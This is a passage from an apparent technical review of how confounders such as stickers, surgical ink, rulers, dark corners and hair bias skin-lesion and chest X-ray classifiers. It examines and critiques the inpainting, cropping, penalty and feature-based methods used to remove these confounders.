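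Attribution maps can sometimes identify a confounder directly. For cardiomegaly, Sourget and colleagues found that a network used both the heart and the patient's pacemaker. Pacemakers are more common in people with heart disease but do not enlarge the heart. In X-rays with the lungs hidden, the maps highlighted areas at the edge of the image with no apparent medical meaning. Such maps may not show a clue spread over the whole image, such as a scanner's noise.

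Testing on images from another hospital can also help, since valid evidence should transfer better than local confounders. Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on 22,004 X-rays from ChestX-ray14, an American collection. For effusion, the network trained on whole images scored 0.72, while those trained with the lungs hidden scored 0.63 when the mask followed the lung outline and 0.58 when it was a box. The networks trained without lungs might therefore have learned local confounders.

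However, all the ChestX-ray14 images were unedited, so every network except the one trained on whole X-rays was tested on an unfamiliar kind of image as well as on images from a new hospital. The network trained on lungs alone, cut out along their outline, scored only 0.53, even though it had learned from the diagnostic region. Separating the two effects would require hiding the lungs in the new hospital's images too, as Bissoto and colleagues hid the lesions in the Atlas.

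## Colored patches in skin-lesion images replaced by inpainting

The stickers in the ISIC images, which most papers call colored patches, are a confounder that researchers did not plant. Nauta and colleagues inpainted them in the training images, retrained their classifier, and compared it with one trained on the original images. They edited only benign images and used no decoy edits, so the presence of an inpainted region carried the same 0.095 bits of information about the diagnosis as the presence of a sticker had.

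### The classifier, the inpainter and the tests

Nauta and colleagues trained on 80% of the 21,804 images and tested on the rest. For both classifiers, they started with a pretrained VGG16, froze its convolutional layers, and trained only the fully connected layers at the end, for ten passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. Training could therefore change how the network combined its existing features, but it could not create new filters for stickers or fills.

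The inpainting network GMCNN was originally trained to fill rectangular holes in photographs of celebrities' faces. To adapt it to skin, Nauta and colleagues masked random ellipses near the edges of sticker-free training images and trained the network for 25 passes to restore them. They say longer training might have improved the fills, but their computing resources were limited. They widened the sticker masks by about four pixels on each side to cover leftover color.

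Nauta and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.4 after looking at the predicted probabilities for both classes, and used it before and after retraining.

They inpainted the stickers in benign test images and pasted stickers into malignant ones. The results for pasted stickers cover the 361 malignant images in which the sticker did not overlap the lesion. Using all 492 malignant test images instead made no significant difference.

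### Results before and after retraining

| Test images | Measure | Trained on original images | Trained on inpainted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Sensitivity | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| All | Specificity | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Benign, no sticker | Specificity | 0.537 | 0.586 |
| Benign, with sticker | Specificity | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Benign, sticker inpainted | Specificity | 0.788 | 0.993 |
| Malignant, unedited | Sensitivity | 0.886 | 0.839 |
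| Malignant, sticker inserted | Sensitivity | 0.191 | 0.512 |

The original classifier used the colored patches. When Nauta and colleagues inpainted them in benign images, the predicted probability of malignancy rose in 99.7% of cases, by 0.268 on average, and the diagnosis changed to malignant for 21.1% of the images. After retraining, inpainting changed the probability by an average of 0.044 in either direction, and 0.6% of the diagnoses changed.

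The malignant images matter more, because a missed cancer can be fatal. The original classifier detected about 320 of the 361 malignant lesions without a sticker and only 69 with one. The retrained classifier detected 303 without a sticker and 185 with one. Inpainting the training images therefore prevented many of the errors, but the retrained classifier still detected 118 fewer malignant lesions with a sticker than without one, about a third of the 361.

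On images without stickers, the retrained classifier missed about 17 more of the 492 malignant lesions but raised about 100 fewer false alarms on roughly 2,100 benign images. Slightly raising the original classifier's threshold could have had the same effect, so this looks more like a shift toward benign diagnoses than a reduced ability to distinguish malignant from benign lesions. The two classifiers' probabilities were closely correlated on these images, at 0.95 for malignant lesions and 0.97 for benign ones.

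### Never seeing a sticker and learning to ignore one

Nauta and colleagues had not expected the retrained classifier to miss so many malignant lesions with stickers. To check whether the stickers had covered important parts of the images, they first inpainted the area under the inserted sticker in each malignant image. The probabilities stayed much closer to those for the unedited images, so the sticker itself had caused the large drops.

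Their proposed explanation is that stickers are out-of-distribution for the retrained classifier. Removing stickers from the training images doesn't teach the classifier that they are irrelevant. The last layer of a network shows the difference. It computes a score by adding up features φₖ of the image x, each multiplied by a weight wₖ:

score = Σ wₖ · φₖ(x)

With the usual loss, the gradient that adjusts each weight is

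∂L/∂wₖ = (p − y) · φₖ(x)

where p is the predicted probability of malignancy and y is 1 for a malignant image and 0 for a benign one. Suppose a feature responds only to stickers. In the inpainted training set it is always zero, so the gradient is zero and the weight keeps its starting value, whatever that happens to be. When a sticker appears in the clinic, that arbitrary weight affects the diagnosis.

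Most features respond to more than one thing. A feature for strong color, for example, might respond weakly to a reddish mole, and training would set its weight based on its response to moles. A bright blue sticker could then activate the feature far more than any mole did during training.

To learn to ignore stickers, a classifier needs training images in which stickers appear but are unrelated to the diagnosis. Relying on stickers then causes errors in one class or the other, so training reduces the weight given to them. SPIRE, the balancing method of Plumb and colleagues, moves the training data toward this condition by pasting stickers into images that had none. The editorial *Special Issue on "Advances in Skin Lesion Image Analysis Using Machine Learning Approaches"* (Mahbod and Ellinger, 2022) mistakenly describes Nauta's method as inserting stickers into all the images. That would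 have made stickers familiar and uninformative, but images without stickers would then have been unfamiliar.

Unfamiliarity may not be the whole explanation. The inserted stickers lowered the probability of malignancy in 93.4% of the images, by 0.216 on average, which is the same direction as the old shortcut. An arbitrary weight could produce such a consistent shift, but so could remnants of stickers in the training images. If the masks missed some stickers or left a colored rim around others, the retrained classifier could still have learned that sticker colors mean benign. Repeating the test with a classifier trained only on images that never had stickers would help separate these explanations.

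The number of malignant lesions that the retrained classifier still misses also depends on the threshold. With stickers inserted, it gave many malignant lesions a probability close to 0.4. A lower threshold would have caught more of these lesions but also raised more false alarms.

### Whether the fill became a new clue

Nauta and colleagues recognize that they may have replaced one confounder with another, but they see little evidence that the classifier used the inpainted areas. In their main check, they inpainted a random ellipse in every test image without a sticker, both benign and malignant. For both classifiers, the changes in probability were centered near zero, with a slight tendency toward benign.

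The sensitivity and specificity from this check are less reassuring.

| Test images without stickers | Original classifier: sensitivity | Original classifier: specificity | Retrained classifier: sensitivity | Retrained classifier: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.868 | 0.586 |
| Random ellipse inpainted | 0.870 | 0.559 | 0.793 | 0.632 |

Inpainting caused the original classifier to miss about 16 more of the 492 malignant lesions and the retrained classifier to miss about 37 more. It also reduced false alarms by about 45 for the original classifier and 95 for the retrained one. A classifier that had learned to associate fills with benign lesions would also lose sensitivity and gain specificity.

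Other causes could have contributed. Nauta and colleagues looked at the images with the largest drops in probability and found that the ellipse often covered part of the lesion. In a few images it covered ruler marks, and in several there was no obvious reason for the drop. Covered lesions can explain why the original classifier's predictions changed too, but they don't easily explain why the retrained classifier's predictions changed about twice as much. The retrained classifier may have given more malignant lesions a probability just above 0.4, so that an equal drop changed more diagnoses.

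The paper gives no measure of uncertainty for these figures. If all the changed diagnoses of malignant lesions went from malignant to benign, the difference of 21 images between the classifiers would have a standard error of about 7, and the choice of test images would be unlikely to explain the difference. The standard error would be larger if some diagnoses changed the other way, and it does not include variation between training runs.

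The covered-area check is better evidence that the fill was not a strong clue, because the probabilities changed little when malignant images had fills in places where a sticker did not overlap the lesion. Nauta and colleagues show these results as distributions and do not report a sensitivity, so a small effect is still possible.

They also find it promising that the retrained classifier recognizes benign images whether the sticker is inpainted or not. But its specificity of 0.993 on inpainted images is hard to interpret, because the same classifier reached only 0.586 on benign images that never had a sticker. The lesions photographed with stickers seem to be easier to classify, and their images differ from the others in ways that inpainting the sticker doesn't remove. According to Penzel and Denzler, the stickers come from a study of moles in children, and Heo and colleagues observe that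 the images with stickers consistently show the lesion at a smaller scale.

The original classifier never trained on fills, so its results give a rough idea of how much easier these lesions are to classify. Its specificity was 0.788 on inpainted images and 0.537 on images that never had stickers, a gap of 0.251. The gap grew to 0.407 after retraining. The classifier may have learned to use the fill, or, without the stickers, it may have learned more about the other characteristics of these photographs. Testing it on pictures from the same study taken without a sticker could show which explanation is right.

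Inserted stickers also pushed the retrained classifier toward a benign diagnosis, so a sticker could have had the same effect as a fill. The specificity of 0.999 with the stickers left in place therefore does not prove that the fill was irrelevant.

Nauta and colleagues warn that a more sophisticated classifier might learn to detect inpainting. Their classifier could not adapt its convolutional filters to the traces GMCNN leaves, but a network that trains all its layers could. They suggest adding randomly inpainted images to the training data if this happens, though that would not give the classifier any more exposure to stickers.

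*CAMEO* provides newer evidence that an unrealistic fill can mislead a skin classifier. It replaces the skin around lesions in training images with either a skin-like texture or a flat color. Performance collapsed with the flat color, which the paper interprets as a new shortcut. An inpainted sticker covers much less of the image and looks much more like skin, so its effect is probably smaller.

### Penalizing attributions to the same stickers

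Rieger and colleagues trained VGG16 on the unedited images with their explanation penalty, CDEP. CDEP splits the network's output scores into β, the contribution of the sticker region, and γ, the contribution of everything else, and penalizes only β. The stickers stay in the training data, and the penalty is meant to train the network to ignore them.

The table gives the latest preprint's corrected scores, averaged over three runs. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of malignant diagnoses that are correct.

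| Training | AUC, images without stickers | F1, images without stickers | AUC, all images | F1, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Ordinary, sticker images left out | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.60 |

CDEP scored highest in every column, but it beat the network trained without any sticker images by only 0.01 in AUC and 0.02 in F1. This gain may be real, since the standard deviations were below 0.006 for AUC and 0.012 for F1. Leaving out the sticker images is an easy way to avoid artifacts because it needs no fill. Although this discards nearly half of the benign images, performance did not drop.

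The higher AUC on all images says little about whether a network relies on stickers. *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* counts stickers in 9,209 of the 19,370 benign images in this version of the data, or 47.5%. If a network ranked all of these below every malignant image and otherwise performed as it did on sticker-free images, ordinary training and CDEP would give

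0.475 · 1 + 0.525 · 0.87 ≈ 0.93

0.475 · 1 + 0.525 · 0.89 ≈ 0.94

which match the reported scores. Both networks seem to have found the sticker images very easy. For the ordinary network, the sticker could be the reason. For CDEP, it could be the lesion itself, the scale of the photograph, or some remaining use of the sticker.

Rieger and colleagues did not test malignant lesions with stickers, the case in which Nauta's classifiers failed most often. We cannot tell from their results whether a penalty protects such patients better than inpainting does.

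Other differences also prevent a direct comparison of the scores. Rieger and colleagues used a slightly different set of 21,654 images, of which 2,282 were malignant, and a larger image size. They report a learning rate of 0.01, a thousand times higher than the one Nauta and colleagues took from Rieger's published code. Even with ordinary training on unedited images, Rieger and colleagues got an AUC of 0.93 and an F1 of 0.56 on their full test set, while Nauta and colleagues got 0.89 and 0.49 on theirs. Comparing CDEP's 0.94 with a score from Nauta's retrained classifier would mix the effect of the method with these differences. In their own experiments, Rieger and colleagues found a modest improvement in overall performance, and Nauta and colleagues found no meaningful change.

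The learning rate may also explain part of the gradient penalty's poor result. Memory limits forced Rieger and colleagues to use small batches and a rate of 0.00001 for this method. Nauta's ordinary classifier, trained without any penalty, also did worse at that rate. The result is therefore weak evidence that penalizing gradients does harm.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* tested CDEP on handwritten digits with a gray square as the confounder. CDEP raised test accuracy by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 points with arbitrary ones, so the penalty apparently helped for some reason other than the location of the confounder. That experiment used different images and a different network, but it suggests that training with the same number of masks in the wrong places would be a useful control for the skin data.

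### Later attempts to make classifiers ignore the stickers

Heo and colleagues compared several methods on the same skin images and masks, using a small network with four convolutional layers. The table gives each group's accuracy in percent. The last column is the average for the two groups without stickers.

| Training | Benign, no sticker | Benign, with sticker | Malignant | Average without stickers |
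|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.9 | 96.5 | 79.6 | 67.8 |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1 | 99.0 | 63.2 | 65.2 |
| CDEP | 72.1 | 98.9 | 62.2 | 67.2 |
| Random noise on the sticker | 62.3 | 97.8 | 71.0 | 66.7 |
| Worst-case noise on the sticker | 65.4 | 99.0 | 71.7 | 68.6 |
| Worst-case noise and gradient penalty | 69.6 | 98.8 | 70.4 | 70.0 |

CDEP's accuracy was 16.2 points higher than ordinary training's on benign lesions without stickers, but 17.4 points lower on malignant lesions. Most of the methods made a similar tradeoff between missed cancers and false alarms, which changing the classification threshold could also do. Combining a gradient penalty with worst-case noise, which the training procedure searches for in each image, gave the best average. Heo and colleagues interpret the smaller difference between the first and third groups as reduced dependence on the sticker. This is plausible,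 but a general shift toward benign diagnoses would also narrow the difference, and none of the malignant images had a sticker.

The typology paper tested six explanation-based methods on a related ISIC dataset. None improved on the 88.4% test accuracy of ordinary training, although most reduced the attribution to the stickers. The exception was the only method that edits images, which adds altered copies of the training images and keeps the originals. With this method, attribution to the sticker area hardly changed, going from 33.2% to 32.7% by one measure and from 35.2% to 36.6% by another. This would be expected if the sticker remained a perfect sign of a benign lesion in the originals.

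Goel, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Model Patching*, also use edited copies but add a loss that directly rewards ignoring the sticker. They train a CycleGAN, a generative model that translates images from one collection into the style of another, to convert images between the groups with and without stickers. The classifier must then give both versions the same prediction. If p₁ and p₂ are its predicted distributions over the two diagnoses and m is their average, the main part of the added loss is

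½ · KL(p₁ ‖ m) + ½ · KL(p₂ ‖ m)

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if the two predictions are identical. It compares two generated images, so traces common to both cannot help the classifier tell them apart. A further term compares the original with the generated versions, which discourages the classifier from using other traces of the CycleGAN.

On the ISIC images, the full method improved accuracy for the worst group by 11.7% compared with a method that only gives more weight to that group. In one example, a classifier trained in the ordinary way labelled a malignant lesion with a sticker as benign, and the full method corrected the error. The method is limited because the CycleGAN learns its translations within each class, and there are no malignant images with stickers to learn from. If the consistency loss applies only to benign pairs,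 it can be close to zero when the classifier confidently labels both versions as benign, even if the sticker changes the underlying score.

A more recent method needs only a few edited images. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, worked with an EfficientNet-B4 trained on the ISIC images. They covered stickers by hand with skin from another part of the same picture and used ten such pairs to correct the trained network. The correction changes a layer's weights W so that the features of the image with the sticker produce the output that the layer gives for the cleaned version:

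W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Here k* holds the features that enter the layer when the sticker is present, and C summarizes the features from the training images. Multiplying by C⁻¹ limits the effect on other images, and Λ sets the size of the correction. The method picks the layer that seems most responsible for the sticker's effect, and can move to another layer as the correction proceeds.

| Network | Accuracy without stickers | Accuracy with stickers | Difference |
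|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Further training, 10 cleaned images | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Further training, 20 cleaned images | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| Correction of the final layer only | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Correction with automatic choice of layer | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

Yang and colleagues treat the difference in accuracy between images with and without stickers as a sign that the network relies on stickers, and their method nearly eliminates this difference. But if the two groups contain different lesions, some difference should remain, because the lesions photographed with stickers are easier to classify. The correction lowered accuracy on sticker images by 25 points without improving it on the others, so the network may have stopped using valid evidence as well as the stickers. Inserting stickers beside malignant lesions, as Nauta and colleagues did, would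 test more directly whether the network had learned to ignore stickers.

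## Rulers, ink marks, hair and dark corners in skin-lesion images

Surgical ink can run around or over a mole, and hairs and rulers often cross it, whereas stickers usually lie beside it. Dark corners, the black area that a dermatoscope's round lens leaves around the edges of a photograph, can fill more than half of the picture. Some of these confounders also give doctors useful information, such as the mole's size.

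### Ink and scale bars in a commercial classifier

Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a convolutional network trained on more than 120,000 dermoscopic images and approved as a medical device in Europe. They photographed 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas, with and without violet surgical ink on the skin, and then cropped the ink out by hand.

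| Photographs | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| Ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The ink raised the number of false alarms among the 107 benign moles from 17 to 58. Winkler and colleagues suspect that the network learned to treat ink as a sign of cancer because it was more common on melanomas in the training images. The AUC fell much less than the specificity, which suggests that the ink mostly raised the scores of benign and malignant moles together. A higher threshold could correct this if every photograph showed ink, but not in a clinic that marks only some patients.

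Cropping reduced the false alarms to 3, fewer than on unmarked skin, so removing the ink can't be the only reason for the improvement. Cropping also removes other surroundings and makes the mole fill more of the frame, and Mahbod and colleagues found that cropping with a margin could help even without ink. Testing cropped photographs of the unmarked moles would have separated these effects. Cropping leaves no filled region for a network to detect, but it works only if the ink doesn't touch the mole.

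Ink marks can also reflect a doctor's opinion of the lesion. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images*, which describes a network that distinguishes melanomas confined to the top layer of skin from those that have grown deeper, mentions a theoretical risk that the more suspicious lesions are the ones outlined. A classifier that learns from such outlines would partly reproduce the doctor's judgment.

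The same research group then tested rulers. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added six kinds of scale bar to photographs of 130 moles, again with 23 melanomas. Without a bar, the commercial network Moleanalyzer Pro had a specificity of 87.9% and an AUC of 0.953. Four of the bars lowered the specificity to between 0% and 43.9%. Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.848 and 0.520, where guessing would give 0.5.

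With the worst scale bar, the network classified all 107 benign moles as malignant. It still missed at least one of the 23 melanomas, since no scale bar raised the sensitivity above 95.7%. Winkler and colleagues found no significant change in sensitivity, but with so few melanomas they could have detected only a large change.

The moles were the same in every set, so the added bars must have caused the errors. The large differences between manufacturers' bars are hard to explain if the network was using them to measure the mole. It seems more likely that the network responded to how a bar looked. The experiment doesn't test removal, and painting over a real ruler could leave a patch that also misleads the network.

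### Which confounders go with melanoma

Pewton and Yap (2022), in *Dark Corner on Skin Lesion Image Dataset*, labeled the confounders in 9,810 ISIC images, half of them melanomas. The table gives the share of training images in each class that contain each confounder, calculated from the paper's counts. The last column gives how much information a confounder's presence carries about the diagnosis, out of a possible 1 bit.

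| Confounder | Melanoma | Other lesions | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark corners | 42.2% | 11.5% | 0.091 bits |
| Hair | 56.7% | 66.1% | 0.007 bits |
| Rulers and other measuring devices | 24.5% | 19.1% | 0.003 bits |
| Ink and other clinical markings | 3.2% | 2.3% | under 0.001 bits |

In this collection, only dark corners are a strong clue on their own. If a researcher fills them all, the presence of a fill will carry the same 0.091 bits of information about the diagnosis, whereas the presence of a filled hair would carry almost none. These shares vary widely between collections. In the training images that Jin and colleagues used for MaskMedPaint, a ruler perfectly predicted malignancy.

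The correlation with dark corners may have a medical cause. Pewton, Cassidy and colleagues (2023) explain in *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* that a photographer can often zoom in until the dark surround disappears, but a large lesion may then no longer fit in the frame. Dark corners can therefore indicate a large lesion, and size is valid evidence. The lens is also 10 to 30 millimeters wide, so its outline can serve as a rough ruler if the device is known.

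### Filling dark corners

Pewton and Yap find the dark region by tracing the largest outline in a black-and-white version of the photograph and drawing the smallest circle that encloses it. They shrink the circle's radius by two pixels to exclude the shaded rim. If the dark region covers a quarter of the picture or more, they crop away as much of it as they can and enlarge the rest with a super-resolution network, which estimates the missing fine detail. They then fill the remaining dark corners using either the Navier–Stokes method or Telea's method, which works inward from the edge of the hole and sets each pixel to a weighted estimate from its known neighbors.

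Both fills leave traces. In Pewton and Yap's example, Telea's method left a thin black line around the circle, and the Navier–Stokes method left a change in color there. The super-resolution step may leave a trace over the whole picture, including the lesion. In the training set, 736 melanomas but only 157 other lesions have dark corners large enough for this step, so such a trace would be a clue to melanoma.

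Pewton and Yap trained 18 networks and report results for the best three. DenseNet121's AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.88 with both Telea's and Navier–Stokes inpainting. EfficientNetB3's AUC rose from 0.82 to 0.87 with Telea's method and to 0.86 with Navier–Stokes. InceptionResNetV2 had the highest AUC of the three on unedited images, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.88 with both methods. Telea's method also lowered its sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.69, while its specificity rose from 0.83 to 0.88.

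They describe the differences as marginal but don't report how much results varied between training runs. It is also unclear which images they edited. They refer to separate networks for the two fills, but attribute the small differences to dark corners that remained in the original training set. The validation images have a similar imbalance, with dark corners in 405 melanomas and 118 other lesions, so a network that used the corners, or traces of their removal, could still score well.

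Pewton and Yap found the attribution maps more encouraging. In their main example, the network trained on unedited images focused on the dark corners and misclassified the lesion, while the networks trained with either fill focused on the lesion and classified it correctly. One image is weak evidence that these networks had learned a better rule.

### Removing dark corners from the test or adding them to training

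In a clearer comparison, Pewton and colleagues trained InceptionResNetV2 on 5,512 images without dark corners and tested it on 4,124 images that all had them, with equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions. They filled the corners only in the test images. They also trained two more networks on images with artificial dark corners, one with hard-edged corners and the other with blurred edges like those of real corners. They tested both networks on the unedited images. In the table, "large" means the dark region covers at least half of the image.

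| Training images | Test images | AUC, all | Sensitivity, large | Specificity, large | AUC, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dark corners | Unedited | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| No dark corners | Navier–Stokes fill | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| No dark corners | Telea fill | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Hard-edged corners added | Unedited | 0.66 | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| Soft-edged corners added | Unedited | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.63 |

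The first network's training images had no dark corners, so it could not have learned a shortcut from them. It still labeled 99% of the benign lesions with large dark corners as melanoma. Pewton and colleagues connect this to the dark brown or black color of some melanomas. Nauta's retrained classifier had a similar problem with stickers.

Telea's method halved the false alarms on images with large dark corners but raised the number of missed melanomas from about 4 to about 118 of 423. The higher AUC suggests that the fill did more than replace false alarms with missed melanomas. For small corners, which cover less than a quarter of the picture, either fill lowered the AUC from 0.63 to 0.62.

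Dark corners explain only part of the network's poor performance. The network had an AUC of 0.88 on validation images without dark corners. But its AUC was only 0.65 on test images where the dark region covered less than 1% of the picture, so these images must have differed from the training images in other ways, which filling the corners could not correct. For example, Pewton and colleagues made up a shortage of benign lesions in the test set with 1,493 images that had been left out of the original balanced collection.

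Adding artificial dark corners to the training images familiarized the network with them without linking them to a diagnosis. This worked better than filling in the corners of the test images when the corners were small or medium-sized, but worse when they were large. The soft-edged version missed about 258 of the 423 melanomas in images with large corners, so Pewton and colleagues overstate its success when they conclude that the network learned to ignore dark corners.

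Combining the two methods gave the best result for large corners. The network trained with hard-edged corners reached an AUC of 0.71, a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.62 when Telea's method had filled the corners in the test images. For the network trained with soft-edged corners, the same fill raised the AUC only from 0.63 to 0.64 on large corners and lowered it from 0.70 to 0.68 on medium-sized ones. Real corners look more like the soft-edged kind, so this network may have had less to gain from their removal.

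The attribution maps were again a poor guide to performance. Of all the combinations of network and test images, the focus on the area inside the circle was strongest when the network trained with hard-edged corners was tested on unedited images with large corners. That network correctly recognized only 13% of the benign lesions in those images.

### Hair and the border of the mole

Hair appears in 5,996 of the 9,810 images that Pewton and Yap labeled. A researcher can exclude the ISIC images with stickers and still have plenty of benign examples, but excluding every image with hair would discard 61% of this collection.

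Accurate hair masks are difficult to make. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, made masks for ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 images, and found dark corners in 9,187, ruler marks in 3,445 and ink in 621. They marked hair and rulers with a segmentation network, ChimeraNet, and corrected its output by hand where necessary. On an earlier skin collection, ChimeraNet classified 98.23% of pixels correctly, but its overlap with the true hair was only 0.65. Most pixels contain no hair, so a mask can miss much of the hair and still have high accuracy. If missed and falsely marked pixels are equally common, an overlap of 0.65 means the mask misses about 21% of the hair and about 21% of the masked area is not hair.

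Both errors matter when a hair crosses a mole. Wegley and colleagues note that hair can resemble the texture of a lesion. A mask might therefore include the thin dark lines of a pigment network, which doctors use in diagnosis, and the fill would erase them. If the mask misses part of a hair at the mole's edge, the fill can spread the leftover dark color and add a false spike to the mole.

Inpainting a hair can change a mole's border even when the mask is accurate. Suppose the mole has a brightness of 0.3, the skin around it has a brightness of 0.7, and a hair four pixels wide lies along the border. A fill that blends evenly from mole to skin gives the four pixels values of 0.38, 0.46, 0.54 and 0.62. This turns a sharp edge into a gradual one and removes any small notch under the hair. A hair that crosses the border at a right angle covers much less of it, so less of the border changes. Because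 an irregular border is a sign of melanoma, smoothing it could make a malignant mole look more benign.

Researchers can measure this damage only if they know what the hair covered. Talavera-Martínez, Bibiloni and González-Hidalgo (2020), in *An Encoder-Decoder CNN for Hair Removal in Dermoscopic Images*, therefore added simulated hair to hairless photographs and trained a network to remove it. They compared the restored images with the originals and with the results of six traditional algorithms. This measures how closely a fill resembles the hidden skin, but a small error at the lesion's border may matter more for diagnosis than a larger one elsewhere. *SegFormer Fine-Tuning with Dropout* (2025) evaluates the earlier step of finding the hair by comparing predicted masks with correct ones on images with no, sparse and thick hair.

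A researcher could measure the effect on diagnosis by adding the same simulated hairs to benign and malignant images, removing them, and comparing the classifier's sensitivity and specificity on the original, hairy and restored versions. Any difference in results between the original and restored versions would be due to the edit.

### Rulers and lost scale

A ruler gives the scale of a photograph. Suppose two moles are each 200 pixels wide, but the ruler's millimeter marks are 20 pixels apart in the first picture and 50 in the second. The first mole is 10 millimeters wide and the second is 4. Filling in the marks removes the scale, so the two moles can no longer be told apart by width.

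If a mole's size helps with the diagnosis, removing the ruler marks discards useful evidence, because their spacing shows the scale and no fill can restore it. The classifier may never have learned to read a ruler, in which case it loses nothing in practice. Researchers could also record the mole's width in millimeters before editing the image and give it to the classifier as a separate number. They would then have to handle photographs without a ruler carefully, because a missing number could become a clue to the diagnosis, just as a missing ruler could.

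Wegley and colleagues put hair and ruler marks in the same mask file, so removing only the rulers requires separating the two first. Ruler marks that cross the lesion cause the same problem as hairs, because inpainting has to redraw part of the lesion. Protecting the lesion with a mask, as MaskMedPaint does, avoids this but leaves those marks in the picture.

### Why identical backgrounds were not enough

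Bissoto and colleagues used identical backgrounds in 2020 to try to remove the influence of seven confounders at once. They chose an average image over a constant color to disturb the network as little as possible. They call the sets of images with reversed correlations, described earlier, "trap" sets.

They also tried a method that leaves the pixels unchanged, called Learning Not to Learn. One part of the network extracts features, a second part uses them to diagnose the lesion, and seven small classifiers use them to detect the confounders. Training improves the seven detectors but adjusts the features to make their task harder. If θ stands for the weights of the feature extractor, its gradient is

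∂L_diagnosis/∂θ − 0.3 · Σₖ ∂Lₖ/∂θ

where Lₖ is the error of the detector for confounder k. The minus sign makes the extractor discard information that the detectors could use. The table gives the AUC for ResNet-18. The clinical photographs in the Atlas are ordinary close-ups taken without a dermatoscope.

| Method | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscopic | Atlas, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
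| Identical backgrounds | 0.624 | 0.705 | n/a |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

Giving every image the same background improved ResNet-18's result on the trap test, but the result was still poor. One reason is that when a hair runs across the whole image, replacing the background removes it from the skin but not from the mole.

Results for Inception-v4 support the idea that much of the problem lies inside the lesion's outline. With identical backgrounds, this network had an AUC of 0.815 on an ordinary split of the ISIC images but only 0.558 on the trap test. The background was uninformative both times, so the difference must come from the lesion area, its outline, or the way the images were divided, but the comparison can't separate these causes. Choosing images by confounder may also have changed the mix of lesions, for example if dark corners are more common around large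 ones.

Learning Not to Learn kept the useful skin around the lesion and scored higher than ordinary training on the Atlas images, by 0.038 for dermoscopic photographs and 0.024 for clinical ones. Bissoto and colleagues conclude that bias has to be dealt with in a network's features because it is so difficult to remove from the pixels. Their trap test only partly supports this, since using identical backgrounds beat the feature-based method by 0.110 with the same network.

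Using all 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, with another network's predictions as the confounder labels, did not improve the feature-based method. Deeper confounder detectors did not help either, nor did applying the reversed gradients later in the network. Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the bias comes mainly from subtle differences in cameras or procedures. If so, even a perfect mask for every hair and ruler would leave much of it in place.

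### The edits compared

| Confounder | Edit | Effect | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers | Inpainted in benign training images (Nauta and colleagues) | Sensitivity with a sticker beside the lesion rose from 0.191 to 0.512 | Stickers became unfamiliar, and only benign images had a fill |
| Surgical ink | Cropped out of test photographs (Winkler and colleagues) | Specificity rose from 45.8% to 97.2% | Cropping also removed skin and changed the framing |
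| Scale bars | Added to test photographs (Winkler and colleagues) | Four of six bars lowered specificity from 87.9% to between 0% and 43.9% | Shows the harm from adding a bar, not the benefit of removing one |
| Rulers | Surroundings repainted in copies of training images (Jin and colleagues) | Accuracy with reversed pairings rose from 14.6% to 34.4%; overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.5% | Many malignant copies still had a ruler |
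| Dark corners | Cropped and filled (Pewton and Yap) | AUC changed by −0.01 to +0.06 | Unclear whether the training images were edited |
| Dark corners | Filled in test images only (Pewton and colleagues) | AUC rose from 0.61 to as much as 0.65 | The test images differed in other ways, and sensitivity fell |
| Dark corners | Added to training images (Pewton and colleagues) | AUC rose from 0.61 to 0.66 | One version missed 61% of melanomas with large corners |
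| Hair | Simulated hair removed by a network (Talavera-Martínez and colleagues) | Measured by similarity to the hairless image | Similarity does not measure the effect on diagnosis |
| Seven confounders | Background made identical in training and test images (Bissoto and colleagues) | ResNet-18's AUC rose from 0.447 to 0.624 on the trap test but fell from 0.722 to 0.705 on the Atlas | Confounders on the lesion remained, and useful skin was lost |
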